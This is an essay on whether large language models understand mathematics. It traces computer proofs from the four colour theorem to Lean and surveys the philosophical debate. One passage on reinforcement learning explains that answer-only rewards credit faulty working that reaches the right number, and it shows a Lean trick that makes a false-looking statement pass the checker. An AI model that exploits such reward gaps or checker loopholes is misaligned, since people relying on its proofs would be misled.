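# Can Large Language Models Understand Mathematics? The Debate Among Mathematicians and the Future of Pure Research

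## What mathematicians mean by understanding, and what a language model does

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text. Mathematicians now use them to find proofs, and the results have divided the profession over whether such a model can understand a proof or a theory as a mathematician does, and over what becomes of pure mathematics if machines can find proofs that no person understands. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, with the help of the company's model Claude. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, accompanied by a short explanatory note.

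Mathematicians call their subject pure when its problems come from inside mathematics rather than from physics, engineering or trade. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, dates the split between pure and applied mathematics to the 18th and 19th centuries and notes that the division has since blurred, since number theory, long studied for its own sake, now has major uses in cryptography. Still, pure mathematicians mostly choose problems because they look deep or beautiful rather than useful, and they settle them by proof. Knowing that a result is correct without knowing why may be of little value to a pure mathematician, though it can be enough for an engineer who needs to use a formula.

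### Truth, proof and understanding

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is either true or false, even though nobody has proved or disproved it. A proof is a chain of steps from accepted assumptions to a statement, and it is correct if every step follows, whether or not anyone has read it. Understanding is a relation between a person and a result. Someone who understands a theorem grasps why it holds and can use it, explain it and extend it to cases the proof doesn't cover.

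Liu treats understanding as a stage of research in its own right, after solving a problem and verifying the solution. The work at that stage is to find out which idea in the proof is essential and how it connects to other results. Enayat likewise separates a proof's power to certify a conclusion from its power to explain it, and draws on Yehuda Rav's 1999 essay *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* Rav held that proofs carry methods, constructions and links to other problems, most of which drop out of the one-sentence theorem at the end. (The topologist William Thurston had put human understanding at the centre of the subject in an essay of 1994.)

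### The chessboard with two corners missing

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black posed a simple puzzle that shows the difference. If you cut two diagonally opposite corner squares off an 8×8 chessboard, 62 squares remain. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the board?

One way to find out is to try everything. On a 4×4 board the search is short enough to do by hand. The square to the right of the missing top-left corner can share a domino with the square on its own right or with the square below it. Either choice forces all the dominoes that follow, here in the order a to f:

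```
 ×  a  a  b        ×  a  f  f
 f  f  ·  b        b  a  ·  e
 e  ·  c  c        b  ·  d  e
 e  d  d  ×        c  c  d  ×
```

Both attempts leave two squares (the dots) that do not share an edge, so no covering exists. A computer can prove the same for the 8×8 board, which has 108 places to put a domino, by running the same kind of search and finding that every attempt fails. But this proof doesn't help with the 10×10 board, which needs a new search, and the amount of computation rises steeply with the size of the board.

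*Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, by Heule, Kiesl and Biere, describes how a SAT solver proves that dominoes cannot cover a mutilated chessboard. A SAT solver is a program that takes a list of true-or-false conditions and looks for a way to meet them all. Here it has one variable for each place a domino could lie, and the conditions require exactly one domino on every square. When the solver hits a dead end, it identifies the dominoes that caused it and adds a condition, called a clause, that forbids that pattern. In one example, a dead end with 30 dominoes on the board yields a clause against a pattern of 14. The finished proof is the list of these clauses, the last of which rules out every arrangement. At a competition in 2018, with boards from 15×15 to 20×20, no solver finished the two largest within the limit of 5,000 seconds. *Apply All, Prove Once*, by Bryant, Battleman and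 Heule (2026), reports that the solver Kissat does finish the 20×20 board, with a proof of over 65 million clauses.

A short colouring argument shows that 31 dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Those corners have the same colour, say white, so 30 white squares and 32 black ones remain. Every domino covers one white square and one black square, so 31 dominoes would need 31 white squares, one more than the board has left.

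This also explains why the two leftover squares in both 4×4 attempts had to have the same colour, a pattern the search revealed but did not explain.

A person who has grasped the argument can extend it without help. It works for every board with even sides, and for the removal of any two squares of one colour. The person can also ask what happens when one white square and one black square are removed. Ralph Gomory proved that a covering always exists in that case, using a closed loop that visits every square once. Colours alternate along the loop, so removing one square of each colour leaves stretches of even length, which dominoes can cover end to end. The person can also see that having equal numbers of each colour does not guarantee a covering. If both neighbours of a corner are removed from a full board, along with two squares of the corner's own colour elsewhere, 30 squares of each colour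 remain, but no domino can cover the corner.

The solver cannot use any of this, because its variables do not represent colour. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, offered the puzzle as a challenge to proof programs in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (1964) because the usual counting argument is hard to express in the logic that such programs used. Most of the difficulty disappears once people supply the idea. Bryant and colleagues built a running count of the colour mismatch into their proofs, which they needed to keep only modulo 3, and reached a 140×140 board before the proof grew to a million clauses.

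Shmuel Winograd, though, found a proof that uses no colours, so it would be too quick to call the colouring *the* reason. McCarthy recalled in a later note to *A tough nut for proof procedures* (1964) that Winograd called his proof "non-creative" because it did without colours. The top row has seven squares. Each horizontal domino in that row covers two of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must cross into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares there, so an odd number of vertical dominoes cross into the third row, and so on down. The total number of vertical dominoes is the sum of seven odd numbers, which is odd. The same reasoning by columns gives an odd number of horizontal dominoes. The total number of dominoes must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31.

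Heule and colleagues found another argument by reading proofs that a solver had produced. Two horizontal dominoes stacked one above the other cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side, so a search can ignore every arrangement that contains the horizontal stack. With this swap and one other like it, a proof for the 50×50 board took about a second to produce. The researchers concluded that programs should look for short arguments of their own instead of simulating human thinking. The new idea started in machine output, but three people studied that output and turned the idea into something people could explain.

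### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof fills the small gaps that the colouring argument above leaves to the reader, because its author writes every definition and step in a language precise enough for a computer to check. In *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, Paulson wrote such a proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. He defines a square as a pair of whole numbers (*i*, *j*), white if *i* + *j* is even, and a domino as a set of the form {(*i*, *j*), (*i*, *j* + 1)} or {(*i*, *j*), (*i* + 1, *j*)}. The script is under 120 lines long and covers every board with even sides. Some of the work went into proving facts that informal accounts skip, such as that the uncut board has as many black squares as white, or that it is finite. Finiteness matters because dominoes can cover an infinite board even after someone removes one black square. Paulson needed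 a couple of hours to find a machine proof that a domino has one square of each colour.

Language models now write many of their formal proofs in Lean, another such language with its own checker. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* describes how a user imports definitions and theorems from a library, writes the statement, and then writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks the result. Rothgang stresses that Lean is not AI. People can use AI to write Lean code, but the checking is ordinary, rule-bound computation.

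The library is Mathlib, a shared collection of formalized mathematics that spares users from building every proof from scratch. Lean's website gives Mathlib's size as nearly two million lines, and the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions. A bug in the kernel could in principle let a false theorem through, so people have written other checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists several that have checked and accepted the whole library, the fastest in about a minute.

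When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in force. Whether that statement means what a reader takes it to mean is another matter. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave a two-line example, in essence this:

```
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem one_plus_zero : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line redefines the plus sign on whole numbers as multiplication. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0, and Lean accepts it because 1 × 0 is 0. The kernel has correctly checked a true statement that looks false. Rute noted that, in May 2025, the official tools did not catch this trick. For the same reason, Lean's reference manual makes its checking conditional on the formal statement corresponding to the intended informal one. Axioms are another weak point. Users can add new ones, a false axiom can be used to prove anything, and the manual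 warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

So somebody has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, even if nobody reads the proof. This takes a few minutes for Paulson's chessboard, but it is much harder when a statement rests on hundreds of definitions. A checker's acceptance also doesn't show that a proof offers insight. Given enough time and memory, a checker would accept a translation of the 65-million-clause proof by the same standard as the colouring argument.

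### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu defines it as a function $p_\theta$ that takes a finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the numbers $\theta$, called the model's parameters. After the words "a domino covers one white square and one", a well-trained model gives "black" a high probability. To write a longer text, the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

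Training runs through an enormous body of text. At each position it computes a loss, $-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token that came next. The loss is near zero if the model gave that token a probability near one, and large if it gave a small one. Training then changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves on to more text. Nobody programs in what a domino is. The text is an unrepresentative sample of mathematics because, as Liu observes, papers record finished proofs and leave out the failed attempts and the intuition behind them.

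Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, get further training by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several attempts $y_1, \dots, y_k$ at a problem $x$. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs Lean if the attempt is a formal proof, and assigns a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. In the simplest version, training then moves the parameters in the direction

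$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success carries a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. Everything in a successful attempt becomes more likely, including steps that did no good. If the program looks only at final answers, faulty working that happens to land on the right number earns the full reward. A Lean check closes that gap, but a clumsy proof still earns as much as an illuminating one.

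People often call language models "statistical", which is a fair description of their training but doesn't specify what the trained network computes. A model can lower its loss on the text "347 + 589 =" by storing the answer, 936, or by adding the numbers. Storage is feasible for three-digit numbers, since there are only 810,000 pairs. There are about $8 \times 10^{39}$ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, so a model that gets nearly all new cases right must be using some procedure that works on pairs that were not in its training data. The training objective does not specify which procedure or guarantee that it is sound, because a rule of thumb that handles the common cases also lowers the loss.

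The chessboard problem has the same ambiguity. The colouring argument has been in print for decades, so a model could reproduce it from memory. A better test is a board missing one white corner and one black one. A model that only repeats familiar text might well answer "impossible", which is wrong. The right answer would be some evidence that the model grasps the idea, but only weak evidence if Gomory's theorem was also in the training text. Researchers can keep varying the question, or they can examine the network's internal workings for the procedure itself.

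### Why the two questions have separate answers

Whether a model can understand mathematics and whether people will go on doing pure research are separate questions, and either answer to one is compatible with either answer to the other. A SAT solver can settle the chessboard problem, though nobody credits it with understanding the problem. Rav imagined a far stronger device, PYTHIAGORA, that would decide any properly stated problem a mathematician typed in. Such a machine need not understand anything, and universities might still stop paying people to work on problems it could settle quickly. Or they might hire more mathematicians to work out why its answers were true.

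If a model understood mathematics as well as any mathematician, it could take over the explaining as well as the proving, and research might end as a paid occupation. But a student's understanding is still valuable even though the teacher understood first. If the purpose of pure mathematics is for people to understand it, a machine that understands and can teach might leave the subject better off. Liu allows for such a split, observing that the advancement of mathematics and the survival of mathematicians "may diverge". Experiments can partly settle what a model can do, but how much it matters that people understand the results depends on what mathematics is for, and mathematicians disagreed about that well before language models existed.

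## Before language models: computer proofs and the value of understanding, 1956 to 2019

In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Two years later Newell and Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and they made similar forecasts for chess and music. According to an essay in Boston Review, the predictions did not come true on time, and no computer beat the world chess champion until 1997. A computer helped to prove a famous conjecture earlier, in 1976, but people planned the proof and the machine worked through the cases.

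### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie, colouring a map of England's counties, noticed that four colours were enough to keep neighbouring counties different. He asked whether the same holds for every map. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the plan of the eventual proof to Alfred Kempe, a barrister whose own attempt of 1879 contained a mistake. Suppose some map needs five colours, and choose one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours suffice for every smaller map. To show that no such map exists, it is enough to find a list of small groups of countries, or configurations, with two properties:

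- The list is *unavoidable*: every map contains at least one configuration on it.
- Each configuration is *reducible*: any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to the configuration, if necessary after swapping some colours.

The supposed smallest map that needs more than four colours must contain a configuration from the list. Removing that configuration leaves a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. This colouring can then be extended to the original map, which contradicts the assumption that the map needs more than four.

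Kempe's list consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five neighbours, and every map has at least one of these. A country with three neighbours is easy to colour, since its neighbours use at most three of the four colours. Kempe's swaps also work for four neighbours, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that they can fail for five. Later mathematicians therefore had to replace the country with five neighbours with larger configurations and prove that every map still contained at least one item on the new list.

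Heinrich Heesch's method for doing this, called discharging, moves numerical charges between countries while keeping their total the same. Suppose three countries meet at every corner (Arthur Cayley had shown that such maps are enough) and every country has at least five sides. Then some five-sided country must border a five-sided or six-sided one. To see why, suppose none does, and give each country with *k* sides a charge of 6 − *k*. Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 12. Now let each five-sided country, whose charge is 1, pass a fifth of it to each neighbour. Five-sided and six-sided countries end with zero. Consecutive neighbours of a larger country touch each other, so at most half of its neighbours are five-sided. It therefore ends with at most 6 − *k* + *k*/10, which is negative when *k* is seven or more. No country ends with a positive charge, so the total cannot be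 12 and the supposition was false.

Testing whether a configuration is reducible means trying colourings. The Birkhoff diamond, a cluster of four five-sided countries, is surrounded by a ring of six countries, which can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and swapping colours turns the other fifteen into colourings that do. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 such colourings. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, found an unavoidable list of configurations whose rings have at most 14 countries. Their published list has 1,482 configurations, which they and the student John Koch tested using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

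Appel and Haken did the discharging by hand, with 487 rules. Laurel Appel, one of the children who helped with the checking, found about 800 mistakes in 700 pages, most of them typing errors. In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) recount Kenneth Appel's memory of an early talk on the proof. Listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, and those under forty could not believe 700 pages of hand calculation. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof in the 1990s, they too worried more about the hand calculations than the computer's. They gave up after a week and produced their own proof, with 633 configurations and 32 rules, using a computer for both parts.

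### Surveyable proofs

Many mathematicians who accepted the four colour theorem still disliked Appel and Haken's computer proof. Frank Bonsall thought the essential element of a proof was personal understanding, which nobody could gain from an argument partly "hidden away in a box". Ian Stewart called the result "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof gave no reason why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations should exist. One head of department kept Appel and Haken away from graduate students. He reasoned that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent proof, since the credit for proving the theorem first had gone.

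In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a different objection, about how anyone knows the four colour theorem is true. In Secco and Pereira's reconstruction of his argument, mathematicians traditionally expected a proof to be convincing, formalizable and surveyable (a person can go through it and see that it is a proof). Nobody could check the four colour calculations in a lifetime, so belief in the theorem rests partly on evidence that computers work as intended, which is the kind of evidence a physicist has for an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem people knew from experience, and that the meaning of "proof" had to change.

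The idea of surveyability comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. Wittgenstein held that people must be able to reproduce a proof exactly and tell whether the result is the same proof. Mühlhölzer, in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable* (2006), compares this to copying a picture. If numbers are written as rows of strokes, a proof that 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 needs rows that nobody can copy reliably without counting, and counting already uses the arithmetic that the proof was supposed to justify. Wittgenstein used the idea to criticize systems such as the one in *Principia Mathematica*, whose proofs of simple sums grow too long to take in.

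Stuart Shanker, applying Wittgenstein's standard strictly, argued in 1987 that Appel and Haken had performed an experiment and proved nothing. Secco and Pereira answer that a program is a rule, and that following a rule is calculation whether a person or a machine does it. A correct calculation, unlike an experiment, must give the same result when repeated. They also use Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, a grasp of why the steps together are enough. The four colour proof is globally surveyable, since a reader can follow why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations is enough to prove the theorem, but no person can check every step. Global surveyability lets it count as a proof, but Stewart's complaint stands, because knowing that such a list would be enough doesn't explain why one exists.

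Tymoczko's claim about certainty has held up less well. Paul Teller objected that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it, since an argument too long for one reader to follow is still a proof in the old sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that calculation by hand also depends on the belief that nobody made a slip, and Laurel Appel's 800 corrections support their point. A draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), filed under John McCarthy's initials, proposed to make the proof "more elegant, intelligible and convincing" by using computers more, with a program that mathematicians had proved correct. In 2004 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the 1990s proof, about 60,000 lines long, and checked it with the proof assistant Coq. This made the theorem about as certain as anything in mathematics, but it did not make the theorem easier to understand.

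Mathematicians did return to the problem, though the department head had feared that nobody would. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that six researchers posted another computer proof in March 2026. Its list of 8,202 configurations is much longer, but a program can remove many of them from a map at the same time. This cuts the number of steps needed to colour a map with *n* countries from about *n*² to about *n* log *n*. The team is now extending its methods to maps on doughnut-shaped surfaces. One of the six, Carsten Thomassen, still wants a proof without a computer.

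### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills a fraction π/√18, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and the graduate student Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, describe a later version of the argument. Take balls of radius 1 and look at one of them. Give every other ball whose centre lies at a distance *t* between 2 and 2.52 the weight

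$$f(t) = \frac{2.52 - t}{0.52},$$

so that a touching ball counts as 1 and a ball at distance 2.52 as 0. The key inequality says that the weights never add up to more than 12. In the grocer's stack each ball touches exactly twelve others and has no more within range, so the total there is exactly 12.

The proof assumes that some cluster violates the inequality. A cluster of at most 15 balls would then violate it too, and its pattern of neighbours would form a network that meets strict conditions and can be drawn on a plane without crossing lines. A computer lists every such network and shows, for each one, that a set of linear inequalities the cluster would have to satisfy has no solution. The proof also relies on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, which a computer must also verify.

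The *Annals of Mathematics* sent Hales's 1998 proof to referees. According to Science, a team of 12 spent four years on it, then told the editor that they were "99 percent" certain but could not vouch for the computer calculations. The journal published it anyway. By then Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof, which an international team finished in 2014. The main checking program has a core of only a few hundred lines, and the longest of the computations took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

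The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one serious one, in the most difficult estimate. They formalized a rewritten proof, so their work doesn't show that the original was free of errors, as Hales and colleagues acknowledge. But it establishes the theorem far more securely than the referees could. Hales told *New Scientist* that the referees' opinion about correctness "no longer matters". A proof like this can still contain useful mathematics. The inequality about the number 12 has also settled two other open problems in geometry, so Bonsall's complaint about the box doesn't mean that people learn nothing from computer proofs.

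### Thurston's answer to Jaffe and Quinn

Mathematicians also disputed arguments that involved no computer. In 1993 Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical Mathematics*, warned against the habit, spreading from physics, of announcing results based on intuition. They compared proof to experiment in the natural sciences, since it makes claims reliable and often yields new insights. When someone takes full credit for a result without a complete proof, they argued, others have little reason to finish the work, and research in the area stops. They wanted authors to label such work as conjecture and leave a major share of the credit for whoever proved it.

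One of Jaffe and Quinn's examples was William Thurston, who had conjectured that every three-dimensional space of a certain kind splits into pieces with standard geometries. He had proved this "geometrization" for a large class of spaces, but they complained that the full proof never appeared and that the claim had become a roadblock.

Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' work is to find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics, not to produce theorems. He gave the example of beginners with a computer, who may print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't want the list. He also attributed the four colour controversy to a wish for understanding rather than doubt about the theorem. This was only partly right, since Wilson quotes a report that many in Haken's audience in 1976 suggested, or hoped, that the printouts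 contained an error.

The essay's main example of understanding is the derivative in calculus. It can be thought of as the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed, the best linear approximation to a function near a point, or what the function looks like under a microscope of ever higher power. Mathematicians learn each of these separately and use them for different purposes, but they all have the same formal definition, so a formal proof need not preserve the differences between them.

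Thurston also described two episodes from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years most people had left the field. He thought they left because his papers were too hard to learn from and there seemed to be little credit left to earn. In his work on three-dimensional spaces, he instead sent lecture notes to about 1,200 people, explained the background and was slow to publish theorems, and the subject thrived.

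The example of foliations is awkward for Jaffe and Quinn, because mathematicians left the field even though its central results had published proofs. But it also supports their point that people leave when one person has taken the credit. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they said that Thurston had steered the discussion away from honest labelling and the need for proof in the written record. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) adds that readers often forget that he was defending his own work. Later events mostly favoured Thurston, whose way of thinking about these spaces outlasted the usefulness of his proof. He had predicted that the general proof of geometrization would not be an extension of his own, and Grigori Perelman's proof of 2002 and 2003 used quite different methods.

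The essay makes a good case that correct theorems can do a field little good, or even harm it, if few people learn how to think about them. But it doesn't show that the explainer must be the person who proved the theorem, or even a person.

### PYTHIAGORA

In a 1999 essay, Rav imagined PYTHIAGORA, a machine that could decide whether any mathematical statement is true, and asked what proofs would then be worth, a question that Enayat takes up for AI. Results from the 1930s show that no program can decide all of arithmetic, but Rav set that aside. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians could stop writing them and ask the machine instead. Rav's counterexample was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Attempts to prove it have produced methods that number theorists use on many other problems, and they would not have gained these methods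 by learning only that the conjecture is true.

Besides giving verdicts, the machine could be used to find formal proofs. A user could ask whether a theorem has a formal proof of at most a million symbols that begins with a certain symbol, try each symbol until the answer is "true", and then do the same for the next position. If such a proof exists, a patient user could write it out in full this way and might still learn nothing from it. Rav's argument therefore shows that neither a verdict nor a formal proof can replace the ideas that mathematicians get from ordinary proofs. The argument is much weaker against a machine whose proofs people can learn from.

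### Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds are not machines

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), argued that no machine could match human mathematical understanding even in principle. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take a formal system F, a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, then F cannot prove G, and so G is true. Lucas and Penrose reasoned roughly as follows:

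1. Suppose a machine can establish exactly the same truths of arithmetic as a human mathematician. These truths are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it does not prove its sentence G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.
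5. The same reasoning works against any machine, so no machine can match the mathematician.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that step 3 assumes too much. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But the argument supposes that F is the mathematician's own reasoning, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. People cannot take the consistency of their own reasoning for granted either. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that looked evident, and Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Penrose tried to repair the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) by considering only what mathematicians can establish beyond doubt, but the new version still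 required them to know that their methods for doing so never fail.

The reply doesn't prove that minds are machines. Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or some problems about whole numbers are beyond any human proof. By his theorem, neither a person nor a program working from the usual axioms of set theory can prove the sentence G for those axioms. Either can add an axiom that the old ones are consistent, but will then face a new unprovable sentence. So the theorem gives no example of a problem that a mathematician can solve and a machine cannot.

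### Forecasts of 2000 and 2019

Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, asked in *Rough Structure and Classification* (2000) whether mathematics would still exist in 2099. He expected computers to be better than people at proving theorems by then. He sketched a conversation in which a program helps a mathematician with a problem by suggesting standard techniques and simple examples, as a well-read colleague might. Gowers expected mathematicians to enjoy this stage, while machines took over the duller parts of research. Later, he thought, mathematicians might only learn to operate theorem-proving programs, which would be a useful skill but hardly pure mathematics as he knew it.

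In 2019 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, predicted a superhuman computer mathematician by 2029. Gowers had allowed a century for this. Newell and Simon's 1958 predictions about computers had also looked ten years ahead.

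## The objection that models only imitate text, 2020 to 2024

Gowers and Szegedy tried to predict when computers would prove theorems better than people do. Once language models could write fluent mathematical prose, critics asked whether the models understood it. They argued that a system trained to continue text learns how mathematicians write but nothing about numbers or shapes, however much text it is given. The argument descends from John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment of 1980.

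### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the shapes it gives as a reply. If the rulebook is good enough, the people outside will think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, even though Searle doesn't understand a word.

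His argument has three premises: a program handles symbols by their shape alone, understanding requires knowing what the symbols mean, and handling symbols by shape is never enough to give them meaning. It follows that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that if he memorized the rulebook and left the room, he would be the whole system and still know no Chinese. This answer assumes that Searle would understand anything the memorized program understood, which his critics deny.

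Searle's Chinese room argument is also less convincing if the questions are about arithmetic. Suppose people pass in sums written in Chinese numerals, and the rulebook gives the ordinary method of adding in columns. After enough sums, Searle would notice that adding one symbol never changes the total, so it must be zero. He could then identify the other nine digits from the way they combine, although he couldn't work out in the same way which character means "horse". Searle already knows about numbers, so the example doesn't show that a program could do this, but it does show that the way people use numerals contains enough information to work out what they mean.

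### The octopus and the parrots

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about systems that learn from text. They imagined two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable, takes the second islander's place, and manages small talk well. Later the first islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

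They defined meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker uses it to convey, which is usually about something outside language. The argument then runs:

1. To learn meaning is to learn which expressions go with which intentions.
2. A language model's training data contain expressions and nothing else.
3. No learner can work out the pairs from the expressions alone.
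4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

Two of their examples come close to mathematics. They argued that a model that had read every Java program, but had never seen any program's output, could not learn to run one. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", which it completed wrongly, and they judged the task to be beyond any model trained on text alone. The same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, trained in much the same way on more text, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. This result doesn't refute their definition of meaning, but it makes their argument a poor guide to what a model will be unable to do.

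Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the objection its popular name in a 2021 paper on the dangers of "stochastic parrots". Much of the paper is about the energy used in training and the prejudices that models pick up from the web. It also claims that a model strings together pieces of language according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves. This tendency of readers is a real danger in mathematics, where they tend to trust a proof written in the right style. But it explains only why people may be fooled, not how a model could produce a correct proof of a new theorem.

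### Does mathematics need contact with the world?

The critics have a strong case with a word like "tickle". Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) note in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that people know what it means because they have bodies, whereas a model can only relate the word to other words. But nobody can touch or feel a number. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1965 that mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets in several incompatible ways without changing arithmetic. He concluded that a number is only a position in a pattern. If he is right, a reader could learn what numbers are entirely from a text that specifies the pattern.

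It is less clear whether text can fix the pattern. In the 1930s Thoralf Skolem showed that the usual axioms of arithmetic, written in the standard logical language, are also true of structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers". The symbols alone therefore don't single out the numbers people have in mind. But human mathematicians face the same problem, since they too learn arithmetic from finitely many examples and rules.

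Thurston's list of ways to think about the derivative suggests a better objection. People understand the slope of a tangent and the speed of a moving body through seeing and moving, while a language model has only descriptions of them. A mathematician who lacked such experience might miss ideas that come easily to others. Yet Bernard Morin, blind from the age of six, helped work out how to turn a sphere inside out, a process that is very hard to visualize. He could still handle physical models, so his case shows only that geometric insight does not require sight.

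### Does good prediction require a model of the subject?

Another reply to Bender and Koller disputes their third premise. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel whose last page reads "the murderer is". A reader must have followed the plot to predict the next word well. Mathematical text has many similar places where a model cannot rely on stored answers, such as the end of a twenty-digit sum.

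*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes how a network represents words. Each word becomes a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The list also changes with the surrounding text, so "play" is represented differently in a sentence about children than in one about the theatre. A model could similarly distinguish a mathematician's "group" from a group of friends. Some philosophers hold that a concept is nothing more than its role among other concepts, and on that view such a network captures at least part of what words mean.

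This reply is weak because a model can often predict well without understanding the text. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an earlier Google language model that came close to human scores on a test that asked which of two statements fitted a short argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements gave away many of the answers. When they rewrote the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

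Mitchell and Krakauer found the field split into two camps. One believed that large networks truly understand language, if not yet as well as people, citing their test scores. The other held that a model has learned the form of language without its meaning, and that people who think otherwise are making the same mistake as users who believed that ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, understood them. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that human understanding relies on compact mental models of cause and effect, which the systems of the time lacked. But they left open whether enough statistical correlations could serve the same purpose, and whether it would then still make sense to call them shortcuts.

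Two later developments bear on the octopus argument. Researchers have found working models of what the text is about inside some trained networks. Developers have also added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its answers are correct and not only from text. Bender and Koller's second premise is therefore false of reasoning models. They had allowed that richer data might teach a model some meaning, so in mathematics their argument now applies mainly to the first stage of training.

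*Understanding Understanding* (2024) contrasts Bender and Koller, who rejected altogether the idea that language models understand, with Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who collected mistakes that seemed to show a lack of understanding. Marcus and Davis's argument gets weaker if the mistakes stop, but no test score can refute Bender and Koller's, because it rests on the definition of meaning.

### Mathematicians' first trials

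In early 2023, Simon Frieder and colleagues tested ChatGPT on exercises from graduate textbooks, proofs with missing steps, Olympiad problems and requests to identify a theorem from a description, and graded the answers by hand. ChatGPT was most useful for looking up definitions and known results. It often seemed to recognize what a question was about but then gave a faulty proof. The researchers rated it well below a typical graduate student. GPT-4, released that March, could handle much undergraduate mathematics but not the graduate exercises. Critics who held that models only imitate text would have predicted roughly this combination of good recall and poor proofs.

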